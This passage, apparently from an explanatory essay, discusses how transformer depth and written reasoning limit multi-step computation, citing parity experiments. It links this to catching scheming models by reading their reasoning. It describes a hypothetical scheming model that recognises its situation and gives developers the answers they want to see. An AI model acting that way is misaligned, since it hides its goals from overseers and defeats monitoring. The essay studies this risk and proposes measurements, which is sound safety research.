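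AISI suggests that deceptive goals probably require a model to generalise to longer inputs and to apply what it learned in training to situations that don't mention it. If so, research on length generalisation might one day help predict when such goals could persist. So far, this research predicts only whether models succeed or fail on formal tasks, which is far from predicting their goals.

### From toy tasks to frontier models

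Even if extra depth did bias transformers towards composing steps, that bias would not determine which steps they compose. Imagine a model that learns from users' ratings, in a setting where the users' beliefs are almost always correct. It could learn to work out what is true and report it, or to work out what the user believes and report that. Both procedures take two steps and get nearly the same ratings, so a preference for composition would not favour either one, just as it would not determine whether "landlord of the teacher" or "teacher of the landlord" is the right chain.

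Depth could still limit how complex a strategy a model can carry out in one forward pass. A scheming model would have to recognise its situation, work out what its developers want to see and choose an answer accordingly. If each of these steps took several layers, a shallow network might be unable to complete them all without writing out its reasoning. This is speculative, since a trained model might also learn to produce the same behaviour in fewer steps.

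A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues showed this with parity. Their transformers wrote down each 1 in the input along with whether the count so far was even or odd, so each new token needed only one update. Most networks trained this way on inputs longer than 35 generalised to length 50, whereas networks without written steps had not generalised at all. A 12-layer network that writes 100 tokens applies 1,200 layers in sequence, but any chain of computation longer than 12 layers has to pass through the tokens it has written.

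For frontier models, the most capable of their time, the number of layers is therefore a poor guide to the total number of steps they can take. It may be a better guide to what they can do without writing out their reasoning, which matters to anyone who hopes to catch scheming by reading that reasoning. But the toy experiments don't show how many steps a given number of layers allows in a frontier model. Such a model has trained on vast amounts of text, so it may have seen the answer to a supposed three-step question, or learned two of the steps as one.

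To measure fairly how far a model can reason without writing, researchers would ask it for immediate answers to questions that chain two, three, four or more facts. They would first check that the model knows each fact separately, and they would use combinations that are very unlikely to appear in any text. Running the same questions on models that differ only in depth would show how many more unwritten reasoning steps each extra layer adds. Developers rarely train such matched models at full size, so the comparison would probably have to start with smaller ones. Finding out what a model uses this reasoning for would require a separate test.
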